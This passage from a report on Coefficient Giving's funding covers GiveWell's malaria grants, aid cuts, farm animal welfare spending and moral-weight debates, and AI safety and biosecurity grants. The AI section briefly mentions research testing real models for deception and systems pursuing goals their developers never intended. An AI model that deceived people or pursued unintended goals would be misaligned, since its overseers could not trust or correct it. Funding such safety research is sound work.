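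The match is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the first-year result alone could also reflect no effect. The evidence is stronger when GiveWell considers all the groups born after a campaign together. It has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit the work for peer review. Trials in other countries also provide good evidence for nets, so the case for them does not depend on this survey.

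GiveWell estimates that its largest grant is about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, above its bar of 6. But when it varied its assumptions, a quarter of the results were 5.4 or lower. Its analysis therefore implies a somewhat greater than one-in-four chance that the grant falls below the bar.

GiveWell worries most that its funding might lead the Global Fund or the US government to spend less on malaria in the DRC, now or in the next round. GiveWell provided 36 percent of the money for the country's previous round of campaigns and will provide about two-thirds this time. The Against Malaria Foundation has long experience of buying nets but has never run a distribution campaign by itself. The national programme will have to coordinate up to 31 campaigns, compared with 21 in the previous cycle.

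### New routes for malaria money

The DRC grant went to a charity that GiveWell has funded for years. Much of the $2 billion for malaria will go through newer channels, starting with the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a partnership between GiveWell and the Global Fund. The Global Fund's board approved the arrangement in late October (Global Fund, 2026). The arrangement lets donors give the Global Fund money that it must spend on malaria, in addition to its ordinary allocations.

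This money will go to fewer countries than the Global Fund's usual grants, all of them with many malaria cases, and will fund only programmes that meet GiveWell's bar. That could help with shortages like the DRC's. The DRC has among the most malaria deaths, but a rule meant to spread money fairly gave it too little for the nets it needed. The arrangement also lets GiveWell work in many countries without building its own relationship with each health ministry.

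The partnership's first round is nearly $55 million, less than 3 percent of the $2 billion. The Global Fund (2026) expects its board to approve the round in mid-December, and the money will pay for work that African governments have already chosen as priorities.

Gavi (2026), the alliance that helps poorer countries buy and deliver vaccines, has announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine programme. Together with the funding for the DRC nets and the first round of the accelerator, that makes up to $545 million for malaria, more than GiveWell directed to all causes in 2025.

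GiveWell aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, and possibly several times as much. Coefficient Giving's $2 billion would cover 80 percent of that minimum in the first two years. Either GiveWell will far exceed the minimum, or it will hold some of the money until it finds suitable programmes. GiveWell says the total depends partly on whether good programmes can expand and whether governments want them.

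Malaria is a natural target for this much money. It killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 95 percent of them in Africa, where most were children under five. More people died of it in 2024 than in 2015, although nets and medicines are cheap and well tested.

### Vaccines, contraceptives and the aid cuts

GiveWell's other grants in 2026 are much smaller. Its vaccination team assessed more than 100 proposals and chose 11 outreach programmes, six of them in the DRC. GiveWell estimates that about one in 13 unvaccinated children in the provinces where it has funded such work dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before age five. VillageReach, a health charity, received $13.7 million to find unvaccinated children in Lomami province, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative received $6.1 million for similar work elsewhere in the country. GiveWell hopes to learn which approach works best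 by funding several programmes at once.

A grant of $10 million over two years went to a United Nations fund that buys contraceptives for up to 54 countries. GiveWell expects the grant to provide 920,000 additional couple-years of contraceptive protection, at about $11 each, and scores it at roughly 19 times the benchmark. By July 2026 GiveWell had also directed around $50 million of the year's grants to urgent needs caused by cuts in foreign aid, including gaps in HIV treatment and family planning.

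Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that total aid fell by more than 20 percent in 2025 and that health aid could be more than 25 percent below its 2024 level by 2030. Coefficient Giving is also responding to these cuts with a $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund, separate from its GiveWell commitments. The fund will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years. Its money comes from Good Ventures, another foundation named the Livelihood Impact Fund, and a private donor.

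Most of this fund's grants will pay for expertise. A health ministry that is losing its American contractors may need to find local organisations to replace them, take control of its data and supply chains, and decide which services it can no longer afford. The fund will also help ministries raise money at home and get more of their budgets to clinics. In some cases it will pay for services directly, such as when a private contribution would release government aid that would otherwise go unspent.

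The potential gains are large because a government's health budget is far bigger than any grant in the fund. But it will be hard to know how much a ministry would have improved without the advice. Net distribution is easier to check because a survey team can count the nets.

### Can GiveWell use the money well?

The most obvious doubt is whether GiveWell can find enough good grants. It raised more than it directed in every year from 2021 through 2025, by nearly $600 million in total, although some of that money paid its running costs. Based on the totals in GiveWell (2026), the gap was widest in 2025, at $189 million.

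In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected operational constraints to stop GiveWell from spending all of the $175 million in 2026. It has since promised nearly six times that amount for the same year.

GiveWell says it grants more when it expects more money. It searches for opportunities to fit its expected budget, so its past spending partly reflects past forecasts. Part of the gap is also a reserve it built up deliberately. GiveWell has grown its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years and asked its researchers to look for larger grants. It had committed over $400 million by mid-2026 and now expects to exceed $1 billion for the year.

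The DRC grant, approved in May, probably accounts for about two-thirds of the mid-year figure, which makes that figure less impressive than it looks. But the grant also shows how GiveWell might direct much more money. A $276 million grant takes more research than a $3 million one, but nowhere near 92 times as much, so a team that doubles in size can direct several times as much money if it makes bigger grants.

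The charities would also have to grow. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) puts the foundation's capacity for new funding at $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. That is about $670 million to $830 million a year, roughly twice the record $347 million it raised in its 2026 financial year. A charity has an interest in giving a high figure, but the number of people without nets makes the need believable. It is less certain that campaigns can expand that fast without losing quality.

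Evidence about the quality of the funded programs will arrive late. The Against Malaria Foundation usually surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after a net distribution. A distribution in mid-2027 would produce its first survey results in 2028, when Coefficient Giving's current commitment has less than a year left. GiveWell's review of its chlorine grant, which found disappointing results, came more than three and a half years after the grant. If the larger grants have similar problems, GiveWell may not find out until it has chosen how to spend most of the $4.5 billion.

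Bigger grants may also favour bigger recipients. The Global Fund, Gavi and United Nations agencies can accept grants of $100 million or more because they already have lawyers, accountants and warehouses. A new charity can't, and it could also lose staff to larger organisations that can now pay more. GiveWell was still making many small grants in 2025, but each one takes research time that could have gone into a large one, and that trade-off gets worse as GiveWell's budget grows.

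### Should one evaluator control so much?

GiveWell's judgements about evidence and the value of different benefits now affect a very large sum. If it overestimates malaria deaths, for example, it will overestimate the value of every net it buys. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56 percent of deaths among children under five in the DRC, a figure it thinks could plausibly be off by 30 percent in either direction. If several independent evaluators guided this money, one such error would affect less of it.

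GiveWell publishes its reasoning, which lets outsiders find mistakes, and it looks for mistakes itself. Coefficient Giving's staff score GiveWell's grants much as GiveWell does, which is also somewhat reassuring, but the two organisations are close enough that they could easily overlook the same problems.

Under the November commitment, Coefficient Giving will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will no longer need Coefficient Giving's approval for each grant. Governments and the Global Fund will still have a say in which programmes they run, but they can't use this money for programmes below GiveWell's bar.

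The Launchpad Funds programme is Coefficient Giving's main new attempt to make global health less dependent on any single funder. Each fund will tackle one problem under a general manager who has the authority and budget to solve it and is accountable for doing so. Funds still developing their ideas get up to two years of support, and those ready to operate get up to three.

These funds could eventually compete with GiveWell for donors and test different assumptions. For now they would be much smaller, since it would take 90 launch grants of $50 million to match the $4.5 billion. Coefficient Giving would also choose which managers to back, so the funds would not be fully independent at first.

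In a short forum post, Dalva makes the more basic objection that the money should go to other causes. Dalva thinks donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies will do much more good over ten years than donations to global health. Moskovitz, quoted in the same discussion, said budgets were "surging" in 2026 "across all categories", so the GiveWell money has not required cuts elsewhere. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since the same billions could have made the other increases larger. But Dalva doesn't estimate the returns, and Coefficient Giving has no common scale on which to check such an estimate.

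### What other donors should do

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both say that GiveWell still needs donations from people who give a few thousand dollars a year. GiveWell expects to keep finding more good programmes than it can fund, and it has promised to tell donors if other options start to look better.

Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that almost any charity can use more money, so people should ask what the next dollar would achieve rather than whether a charity is "full". He puts the cost-effectiveness of the DRC grant at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, and suggests that the Against Malaria Foundation's next project could be less cost-effective and still beat most alternatives.

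The idea is useful, but 16 is an average. GiveWell made the grant large enough to include provinces much closer to its bar, so another dollar for nets in the DRC would probably do less good than that. The same is true of donations to GiveWell as a whole. Coefficient Giving will pay for many of the best grants anyway, so a small donor's money may fund additional programmes at the bottom of the list, which score about 6 times the benchmark. That is a quarter less than in late 2025, but still better than giving poor households cash.

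For the next year or so, delays in granting donations may matter more than this fall in effectiveness. GiveWell probably started its 2026 metrics year with about $479 million. If it receives Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and other donors repeat the $516 million they gave in 2025, it will have about $2 billion, and it expects to grant somewhat more than $1 billion. That could leave nearly $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving has promised another $1.5 billion for core grants in 2027, so a donation made now could easily wait a year or more before GiveWell grants it.

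Lewars thinks this should bother only donors who want their money to work quickly. He distinguishes between money GiveWell has not committed, money it has committed to future work (such as nets for 2029), and money already in use. He suggests watching whether the uncommitted amount grows or shrinks, and quotes GiveWell's advice that donors may pause their giving if they want to see whether it draws that amount down.

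Coefficient Giving argues against waiting to donate, because giving now helps GiveWell and its charities grow in time for the larger sums Coefficient Giving expects. This argument was stronger before Coefficient Giving promised the $4.5 billion. GiveWell can already hire with confidence, and another thousand dollars will not speed up its growth.

A stronger reason for ordinary donors to keep giving is that they would help GiveWell keep its best programmes running if Coefficient Giving cut its support. If these donors give the same amount as last year, Coefficient Giving will supply about two-thirds of the money behind GiveWell's grants in 2026, a larger share than in 2022. GiveWell's fundraising fell sharply when Open Philanthropy cut its support in 2023, and a cut after 2028 could be far larger.

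GiveWell now recommends that donors give to its All Grants Fund, saying that flexibility matters more at its new size. For the previous three years it had invited donors to choose a fund based on how much certainty they wanted. Those who want to support only the four proven programmes can still give to the Top Charities Fund, whose six-month limit also suits people who dislike delay.

Lewars recommends that donors with millions to give consider other options, such as education, violence against women, funds devoted to a single problem, or earlier-stage charities. He acknowledges that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could benefit from this advice. GiveWell's lower bar does make it easier for alternatives to compete. But Lewars gives no cost-effectiveness estimates for his suggestions, so a donor would have to do the research, or pay for it, to find out which ones exceed 6 times the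 benchmark.

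## Farm animal welfare: a small share of the budget and a large share of its field

Farm animal welfare probably takes between 6 and 10 percent of Coefficient Giving's annual budget, but that money makes up about a quarter of the world's spending on advocacy for farmed animals. Lewis Bollard has led Coefficient Giving's farm animal work since 2015. GiveWell funds only programmes for people, so none of the $4.5 billion for its recommendations will go to animals.

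### A quarter of the world's spending

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had given a total of about $130 million for farm animals. It gave around $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, though some of that probably paid for several years of work.

In a forum Q&A in May 2024, Bollard estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about a quarter of worldwide spending on farm animal advocacy, and said that $100 million would be more than his whole budget. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* surveyed 211 organisations in 50 countries, which spent $259.6 million that year. A quarter of that is about $65 million, or 10 percent of everything Open Philanthropy directed in 2024. This is close to Vasco Grilo's calculation that 9.98 percent of all the money in the grants database up to February 2024 had gone to animals.

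Coefficient Giving's figure of over $400 million for global health and wellbeing in 2025 includes spending on both people and farm animals. The low estimate for 2025 below assumes the animal budget did not change, and the high estimate assumes it grew by 29 percent, the same rate as the rest of Coefficient Giving's spending outside AI and biosecurity.

| Period | Estimated farm animal grants | Share of all giving |
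|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2024 | about $300m | 10% |
| 2024 | about $65m | 10% |
| 2025 | $65m–$84m | 6.5–8% |
| Total to the end of 2025 | over $400m | about 10% |

Nearly every Coefficient Giving fund has a larger budget in 2026, and the animal fund's may have grown a great deal. Even if that budget doubled to $130 million, it would be 13 percent of what Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommendations for that year.

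The whole field is small. Farmed Animal Funders, a donor network that is now Senterra Funders, estimated that the field spent about $200 million in 2020. *The USD120 million question* (2026), by a Senterra staff member, puts yearly donations to the field at about $300 million. Coefficient Giving would still account for about a quarter of that. GiveWell's $276 million grant for bed nets in the DRC was larger than the combined 2024 spending of all 211 organisations in the survey.

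Open Philanthropy supplied half to two-thirds of the money for groups that Bollard considers evidence-based. He has seen groups that get most of their income from Open Philanthropy hesitate to plan for growth because they worry about relying on one funder. His team also limits how much of a group's budget it will provide, so a donation from someone else can sometimes allow it to make a larger grant. There are few other big donors. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Senterra's members, who include Coefficient Giving, account for about 75 percent of worldwide giving in the field.

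This concentration has also drawn political criticism. Farmers Weekly's *Silicon Valley cash shapes UK animal welfare agenda* lists £10.2 million for the charity Compassion in World Farming from 2021 to 2025, some of it for work elsewhere in Europe, and £2 million for the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation. Former farming ministers from both main British parties warned that foreign money could give charities more leverage than government departments or industry bodies have. The charities replied that their work reflects what the British public wants.

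### What the money buys

Bollard ranks eleven approaches by how optimistic he is about them. Campaigns to change how companies treat animals come first, followed by alternative proteins (replacements for meat, eggs or milk), new farm technology, and building up advocacy groups in poorer countries. Persuading people to become vegan comes ninth.

A corporate campaign usually starts with a charity privately asking a supermarket or restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, campaigners protest, write to its customers and publicise conditions at its suppliers until it agrees. A large company may buy eggs from millions of hens, so a few campaigners can affect far more animals this way than by persuading shoppers one at a time. Charities use the same method to get companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for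 meat. Companies that sign it promise more space, less painful slaughter and slower-growing breeds.

According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave The Humane League, an American charity, $10 million as general support, so the League could decide how to use it. The League runs its own campaigns and also manages the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of more than 80 organisations in 67 countries. It advises these groups and makes grants to them. Money from Good Ventures may therefore pass through two charities before it funds negotiations with companies that buy eggs.

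Other grants are much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Compassion in World Farming* records that Open Philanthropy gave the charity about $663,000 in May 2025 for two years of talks with companies in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America about cages and meat chickens. That is about $330,000 a year for two regions with more than half the world's people.

Work outside rich countries is scarce. According to the Stray Dog Institute, organisations based in North America and Europe do 94 percent of the spending, and about 90 percent of their money stays in their home regions. Those two regions receive around 85 percent of the total, although most farmed animals live elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *Farm Animal Welfare* lists several grants that address this. In 2025 the funder gave almost $1 million to the Brazilian group Alianima to help get companies to keep existing promises, and $600,000 to a Brazilian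 scheme that certifies farms.

Fish receive little money relative to their numbers. In the survey, 11 percent of spending, or about $29 million, went to aquatic animals. Farmers slaughter over 100 billion fish a year, and Coefficient Giving estimates that they reliably stun only about 0.5 percent of them first, mostly salmon. In 2026 it offered about $7 million for inventions that would make catching and killing fish less painful. Bollard thinks slowing the growth of fish farming is nearly impossible, because production moves elsewhere as long as people want to eat fish. His grants therefore aim to improve conditions, partly through certification. Open Philanthropy expects a new standard from the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies fish farms, to improve the lives of 1.2 billion fish once farms adopt it.

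Alternative proteins are a longer-term bet. If substitutes became as cheap and tasty as meat, farms might raise fewer animals without advocates having to persuade companies. Much of the advocacy seeks public research money, and governments provided around $500 million of it in 2024. Senterra expects each dollar spent on this lobbying to bring in about five dollars of public money. But it estimates that governments would need to spend about $9.5 billion more for these products to compete at scale, so even successful lobbying would leave most of that need unmet.

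### Three billion animals

Coefficient Giving estimates that its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely through companies' commitments to change their supply chains. It projects that these reforms, if they stay in place, will help another 10 billion over the next ten years, even if its grantees win no further reforms.

Berger's letter gives these totals without showing how they were calculated. Any such estimate requires multiplying the number of animals a reform covers by the share of companies that comply and the number of years the reform lasts. It also requires judging how much credit the funder deserves, since other donors paid for some campaigns and some companies would have changed anyway.

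Chickens make the totals large. A chicken raised for meat lives four to six weeks, so one barn adds several flocks a year to the count. *Ten big wins in 2024 for farmed animals* describes a promise by almost all of the largest British retailers to give around 350 million chickens about 20 percent more space. If the retailers sell that many chickens each year, the promise would account for 3.5 billion animals over a decade, about a third of Coefficient Giving's projection. The improvement for each bird is modest, but Sainsbury's, one of the retailers, reported 29 percent less sickness.

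The programme has cost a little over $400 million in total. Divided among 3 billion animals, that is about 14 cents per animal, or seven animals per dollar. Including the projected 10 billion would raise the number of animals per dollar to about 30. Both figures are well below Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 200 hens per dollar, but his estimate covered only some unusually successful campaigns, and the $400 million also paid for research and work that may take decades.

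Companies have kept their cage-free promises much better than their promises about meat chickens. More than 1,000 have now gone completely cage-free as promised, compared with about 200 a decade earlier. But in 2024 Bollard believed that most American companies that had signed the Better Chicken Commitment had made no progress on switching breeds. Switching is the most expensive part of the commitment because slower-growing birds need more feed, and most big American producers had refused to raise them even when their customers asked. In Denmark and the Netherlands, by contrast, nearly all the chicken in shops came from higher-welfare breeds.

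New promises have also become rarer. A reader in the same session counted 494 new commitments of all kinds in 2019 on ChickenWatch, a public tracker, but only 149 in 2023. The reader warned that the tracker might have missed some and that later commitments might cover more animals. The 10 billion figure depends only on past reforms, so a slowdown would not affect it, but broken promises or repealed laws would. In 2024 House Republicans proposed to override state laws such as California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs and meat from tightly confined animals.

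### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. If the farm animal budget was about $65 million, the cut to animal work was less than $6.5 million a year.

Good Ventures didn't name the sub-causes, but a reader commenting on *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger's forum post about the decision, listed wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and the possible moral status of AI systems. The farm animal budget stayed the same, so money that would have gone to shrimp could go to chickens, pigs or farmed fish instead.

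Good Ventures said the reason was its leaders' limited time. It had added causes quickly, each one needed their attention, and they wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

In the discussion, Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of a cause that took effort from him even though he wasn't convinced of it: "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet". He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over. Many readers concluded that he was worried about his reputation. He objected that this was too narrow, because the work also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money.

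A critic replied that much of effective altruism's distinctive contribution to animal welfare came from strange ideas. Other animal groups were already campaigning for chickens and promoting alternative proteins before the movement's donors arrived, but work such as stunning shrimp before slaughter got funding only because those donors were willing to consider it. On this view, a funder that supports only work on familiar animals gives up its main advantage over ordinary animal charities.

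The sums were small for Good Ventures but large for the grantees. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in nature, spent $4.41 million in 2023, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, and had relied on Open Philanthropy for about half its budget. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, has since promised to support several of the groups that lost funding. It has not published a list of them because at least one group thought being named could harm its reputation.

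The research organisation Rethink Priorities also lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. It reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the Navigation Fund would support its insect work through 2026, but that its other projects in these areas had no secure funding.

The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations from many people, now provides some funding for shrimp welfare. It gave $290,000 to start campaigns that won promises from six large European retailers in ten months. The fund says these promises cover billions of shrimp. That would be a very large result for the money if the retailers keep their promises and shrimp can suffer. When it reported this, the whole fund had granted only $4.2 million in 2025 and planned to grant another $2 million, so it could not have replaced Good Ventures on its own.

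In October 2025 Good Ventures announced that it was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and a few other subjects. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

### The case for giving animals most of the money

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (Ariel Simnegar, 2023) makes the best-known case for a larger animal budget. "Neartermist" means roughly what Coefficient Giving calls global health and wellbeing. Simnegar calculated that animal welfare had received an average of 17 percent of this money each year, and wanted Open Philanthropy to raise that share over several years until it approached a majority.

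The argument relies on research that Open Philanthropy itself funded. In 2021 it gave Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study moral weights, meaning how much an animal's welfare should count compared with a human's. A team of philosophers, psychologists, animal scientists and a vet reviewed the evidence on what different species can feel and estimated each species' "welfare range", the difference between the best and worst states it can experience. Simnegar concludes from this work that an injury probably hurts a chicken about a third as much as a similar injury hurts a human.

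Simnegar combined these weights with estimates of what cage-free campaigns achieve and concluded that the average campaign did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, calculated that for this ratio to hold, improving a chicken's conditions for 0.85 of a year would have to be worth as much as a whole year of human life.

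With Karnofsky's old figure of $100 per year of human life, the steps fit together like this:

- A dollar to a GiveWell charity buys 0.01 human years.
- A dollar to a campaign improves about 8.5 chicken-years.
- 8.5 chicken-years × 1.18 = 10 human years.
- 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000.

The 8.5 figure is worked backwards from the other numbers, but it is not unreasonably high. A 2019 analysis by Saulius Simcikas, which Simnegar cites, estimated that corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar.

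The 1.18 figure is more surprising, because it means a better year for a chicken is worth more than an entire year of human life, even if a chicken's feelings count a third as much as a human's. For that to be true, cages must be so bad that leaving one benefits a hen about three and a half times as much as a year of good health would (1.18 ÷ 0.33). That is possible if intense pain can be much worse than ordinary health is good, but a reader could accept the moral weight and reject this assumption, or the reverse.

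Simnegar argues that the conclusion holds even if the assumptions change a lot. The campaigns would still be 10 times as good as GiveWell's charities if pleasure and pain were only 1 percent of what makes a life go well and chickens had none of the other 99 percent. They would also be 10 times as good if a unit of human welfare mattered 100 times as much as a chicken's just because it is human. To avoid the conclusion, a donor would have to discount chickens' welfare by a factor of about 1,000. Simnegar considers that very hard to defend, because a person who cannot speak, or who will never be more intelligent than a pig, doesn't matter 1,000 times less than anyone else.

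But this safety margin is based on the average campaign's cost-effectiveness. Simnegar allows that the next campaign might be 10 times less cost-effective than the average, which would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 100. Either of the 100-fold discounts alone would then make the two causes equal, and a donor who also accepted even a small part of the other discount would prefer bed nets.

### How Open Philanthropy replied

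Oehlsen put the gap between the next animal grant and the next human one "within one order of magnitude, not three", or at most about tenfold. She thought this was well within the margin of error.

Oehlsen estimated that the next opportunity was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in Simcikas's analysis, because Open Philanthropy had already funded many of the strongest campaigns. That alone reduces 1,000 to 200, so the other assumptions must differ by a combined factor of at least 20 to reach 10 or less. Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities, based partly on earlier work by its own researcher Luke Muehlhauser, and a narrower range between the best and worst experiences. She declined to give the numbers because she was too unsure of them.

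Her point about diminishing returns is convincing. At 200 hens per dollar, a $10 million grant would free 2 billion hens, about a quarter of all those alive at any one time, and four such grants would free every caged hen in the world. Later campaigns cannot have freed hens at that rate, though the early ones may have.

The margin of error is a weaker reason for leaving the budget where it was. The true gap could favour either side, and if the best guess still favours animals, that supports giving them somewhat more. In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved hundreds of millions of dollars to GiveWell's recommendations partly because their estimated marginal returns were a third higher, although it described those estimates as rough too. It treats the animal comparison differently because of worldview diversification, under which people and animals have separate budgets and funding bars. In 2023 Oehlsen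 was unsure whether Open Philanthropy should keep this arrangement or try to equalise returns between the two. If it chose to equalise and found a large gap, she expected the budgets to change, after plenty of notice to staff.

Simnegar thanked her but noted that she hadn't answered the main questions, including how much more Open Philanthropy values a human's welfare just because it is human. Other readers were puzzled that Open Philanthropy had paid for Rethink's weights and then not used them. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a funder can learn from a study without adopting its conclusions.

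### Two answers from the same beliefs

Shulman also thought that Rethink's method was bound to favour small animals. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a donor thinks a chicken is equally likely to matter as much as a human or a thousandth as much.

If the donor sets the value of a human at 1, the chicken is worth either 1 or 0.001, an average of about 0.5. If the donor sets the value of a chicken at 1, the human is worth either 1 or 1,000, an average of about 500, so a chicken is worth about 1/500 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of 250, though the donor's beliefs are the same. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. Rethink fixed the human value, and Shulman argued that this choice largely determined its results.

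He thought the choice mattered because a bigger brain might allow much more welfare. Pain or pleasure changes far more computations in a large brain than in a small one, and even a modest chance that the number of computations is what counts could greatly raise the expected value of large animals.

Bob Fischer, who led Rethink's project, replied that the team had considered the problem and still thought its approach worth developing. He also questioned whether larger brains mean stronger feelings, since an intelligent animal can work out what to avoid and so may need less pain to keep it out of danger. Some theories imply that an elephant suffers far more than a fly, and others that it suffers less. Fischer wanted a method in which the most extreme theory would not decide the result merely because it is extreme.

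Nobody has settled this, so the ratio of 1,000 deserves little confidence. But Shulman still favoured animal welfare at the margin over Open Philanthropy's other global health and wellbeing grants, because so few people fund it. That argument is much less fragile than one that relies on a precise moral weight.

### How much more could the field use?

A donor who accepts all of Simnegar's numbers still needs projects to fund. Simnegar quotes Amanda Hungerford, who worked on Open Philanthropy's animal grants, as saying that the team had to turn down projects that could probably do a lot of good. That suggests animal welfare projects could use more money, but it doesn't show how much more.

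*The USD120 million question* gives the most detailed estimate of how much more money large animal funds could use in 2026. Its author asked four of them, including Coefficient Giving's, and together they proposed $185.4 million. The author reduced this to about $120 million after removing overlaps and weaker plans and allowing for a shortage of grantmakers. A little over half of that would expand existing work, and most of the rest would test new ideas. The author works for one of the four funds and wrote the estimate to attract new donors, particularly employees of the AI company Anthropic.

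Projects were included if they were roughly competitive with cage-free campaigns, which could mean only a tenth as cost-effective. A project at that level would be 20 times as good as GiveWell's charities if cage-free campaigns are 200 times as good, but would only match GiveWell's charities if cage-free campaigns are 10 times as good. The value of a large expansion therefore depends again on the moral weights.

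In 2025 Simnegar's proposal would have been just about feasible. Half of the $400 million for global health and wellbeing is $200 million, which is $116 million to $135 million more than animals probably received. That increase is close to the estimate of $120 million for the four funds, and less than the $185.4 million the funds themselves proposed. The proposal is no longer feasible in the short term, because matching the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 would take more than three times what the field now receives from all donors.

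A smaller increase would not face this obstacle, and the reasons against it have more to do with the donors. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that an organisation wholly committed to animals would lose influence with other philanthropists. Simnegar replied that spending most of the budget on animals would still leave money for other causes, and that Open Philanthropy had become the biggest funder of work on AI risk, another unusual cause, without apparent harm to its ability to give. But the money belongs mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz, and the 2024 withdrawal showed that they will turn down animal work their advisers would have funded.

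## Existential risk: AI safety and biosecurity grants

Emily Oehlsen leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity. Her teams work mainly on existential risks, meaning disasters that could kill nearly everyone or leave civilisation unable to recover. GiveWell makes no grants to reduce these risks. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. By September it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, five times as much as in all of 2024.

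### What the AI figures cover

Coefficient Giving publishes AI totals under two easily confused definitions. The narrower one, technical AI safety, covers research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on limiting the damage when they don't. The wider one adds fieldbuilding and security, such as protecting AI models from theft.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone | $46m | $157m | No figure yet |
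| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | Over $1,000m expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |

If staff calculated both AI figures the same way, security and fieldbuilding received about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Technical research grew much faster, and its share of the wider total rose from 27 to 45 percent.

The $351 million may leave out grants for AI governance, meaning laws, standards and institutions for controlling AI. These grants come from Navigating Transformative AI, the fund that also pays for technical research, and Coefficient Giving does not report a separate total for them. The line between governance and technical grants is not strict, though. An AI grant that Coefficient Giving highlighted in September 2026 went to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and is starting to study the economics of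 AI. That work probably helps policymakers at least as much as it helps engineers.

The fund's public list doesn't settle the question. Manifund (2026), a platform for funding charitable projects, counted $324.3 million in grants on the list for 2025. That is less than the $351 million, even though the list includes any published governance grants. Either grants worth at least about $27 million are missing from the list, or another fund paid for some of the work.

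The 2026 figure needs a different caution, because some of this year's large grants cover several years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, is to receive more than $70 million over two. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it makes them, its grantees will spend much of the 2026 total in 2027 and later.

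### From too few ideas to too few grantmakers

When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, it had trouble finding people to fund because few researchers worked on the problem, and nobody was sure which research would help. According to Coefficient Giving, the early grants therefore went mostly to training programmes and new research centres, which had a lot of freedom to try different approaches.

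One of these grants, for $250,000 in 2019, went to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to run a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway.

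Grantmaking was sometimes slow even after the field had grown. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical work for a year or two, and said the organisation had struggled to hire people with the right skills. He also said that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Each shortage can worsen the other, because researchers have little reason to write proposals when nobody is making grants, and a funder has little reason to hire when it receives few good proposals.

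By early 2025 Open Philanthropy thought more capable AI models had made experiments more informative, because researchers could now test for behaviour such as deception in real systems instead of reasoning about imaginary ones. It believed the field was now short of money and people, and no longer short of useful research directions. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited researchers to apply for funding to prepare for AI systems that might pursue goals their developers never intended. It set out the research directions that staff most wanted to support, and the team adopted a faster process for approving applications.

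The call helped technical safety grants more than triple in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. The average grant was under $785,000, so most of the growth came from many fairly small grants.

The grants became much bigger in 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from this year. Its staff now encourage organisations they trust to ask for more money, including for computing power and salaries that can compete for top researchers. Epoch AI's new grant averages about $23 million a year, compared with less than $9 million a year over the previous four years.

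Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. By deciding this quickly, it will presumably make some grants that a longer investigation would have ruled out. It is betting that these mistakes will do less harm than delay, because it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years.

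This growth was somewhat surprising. In March 2026 Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could use large sums in the future. Six months later, the total was on track to be nearly three times the 2025 figure.

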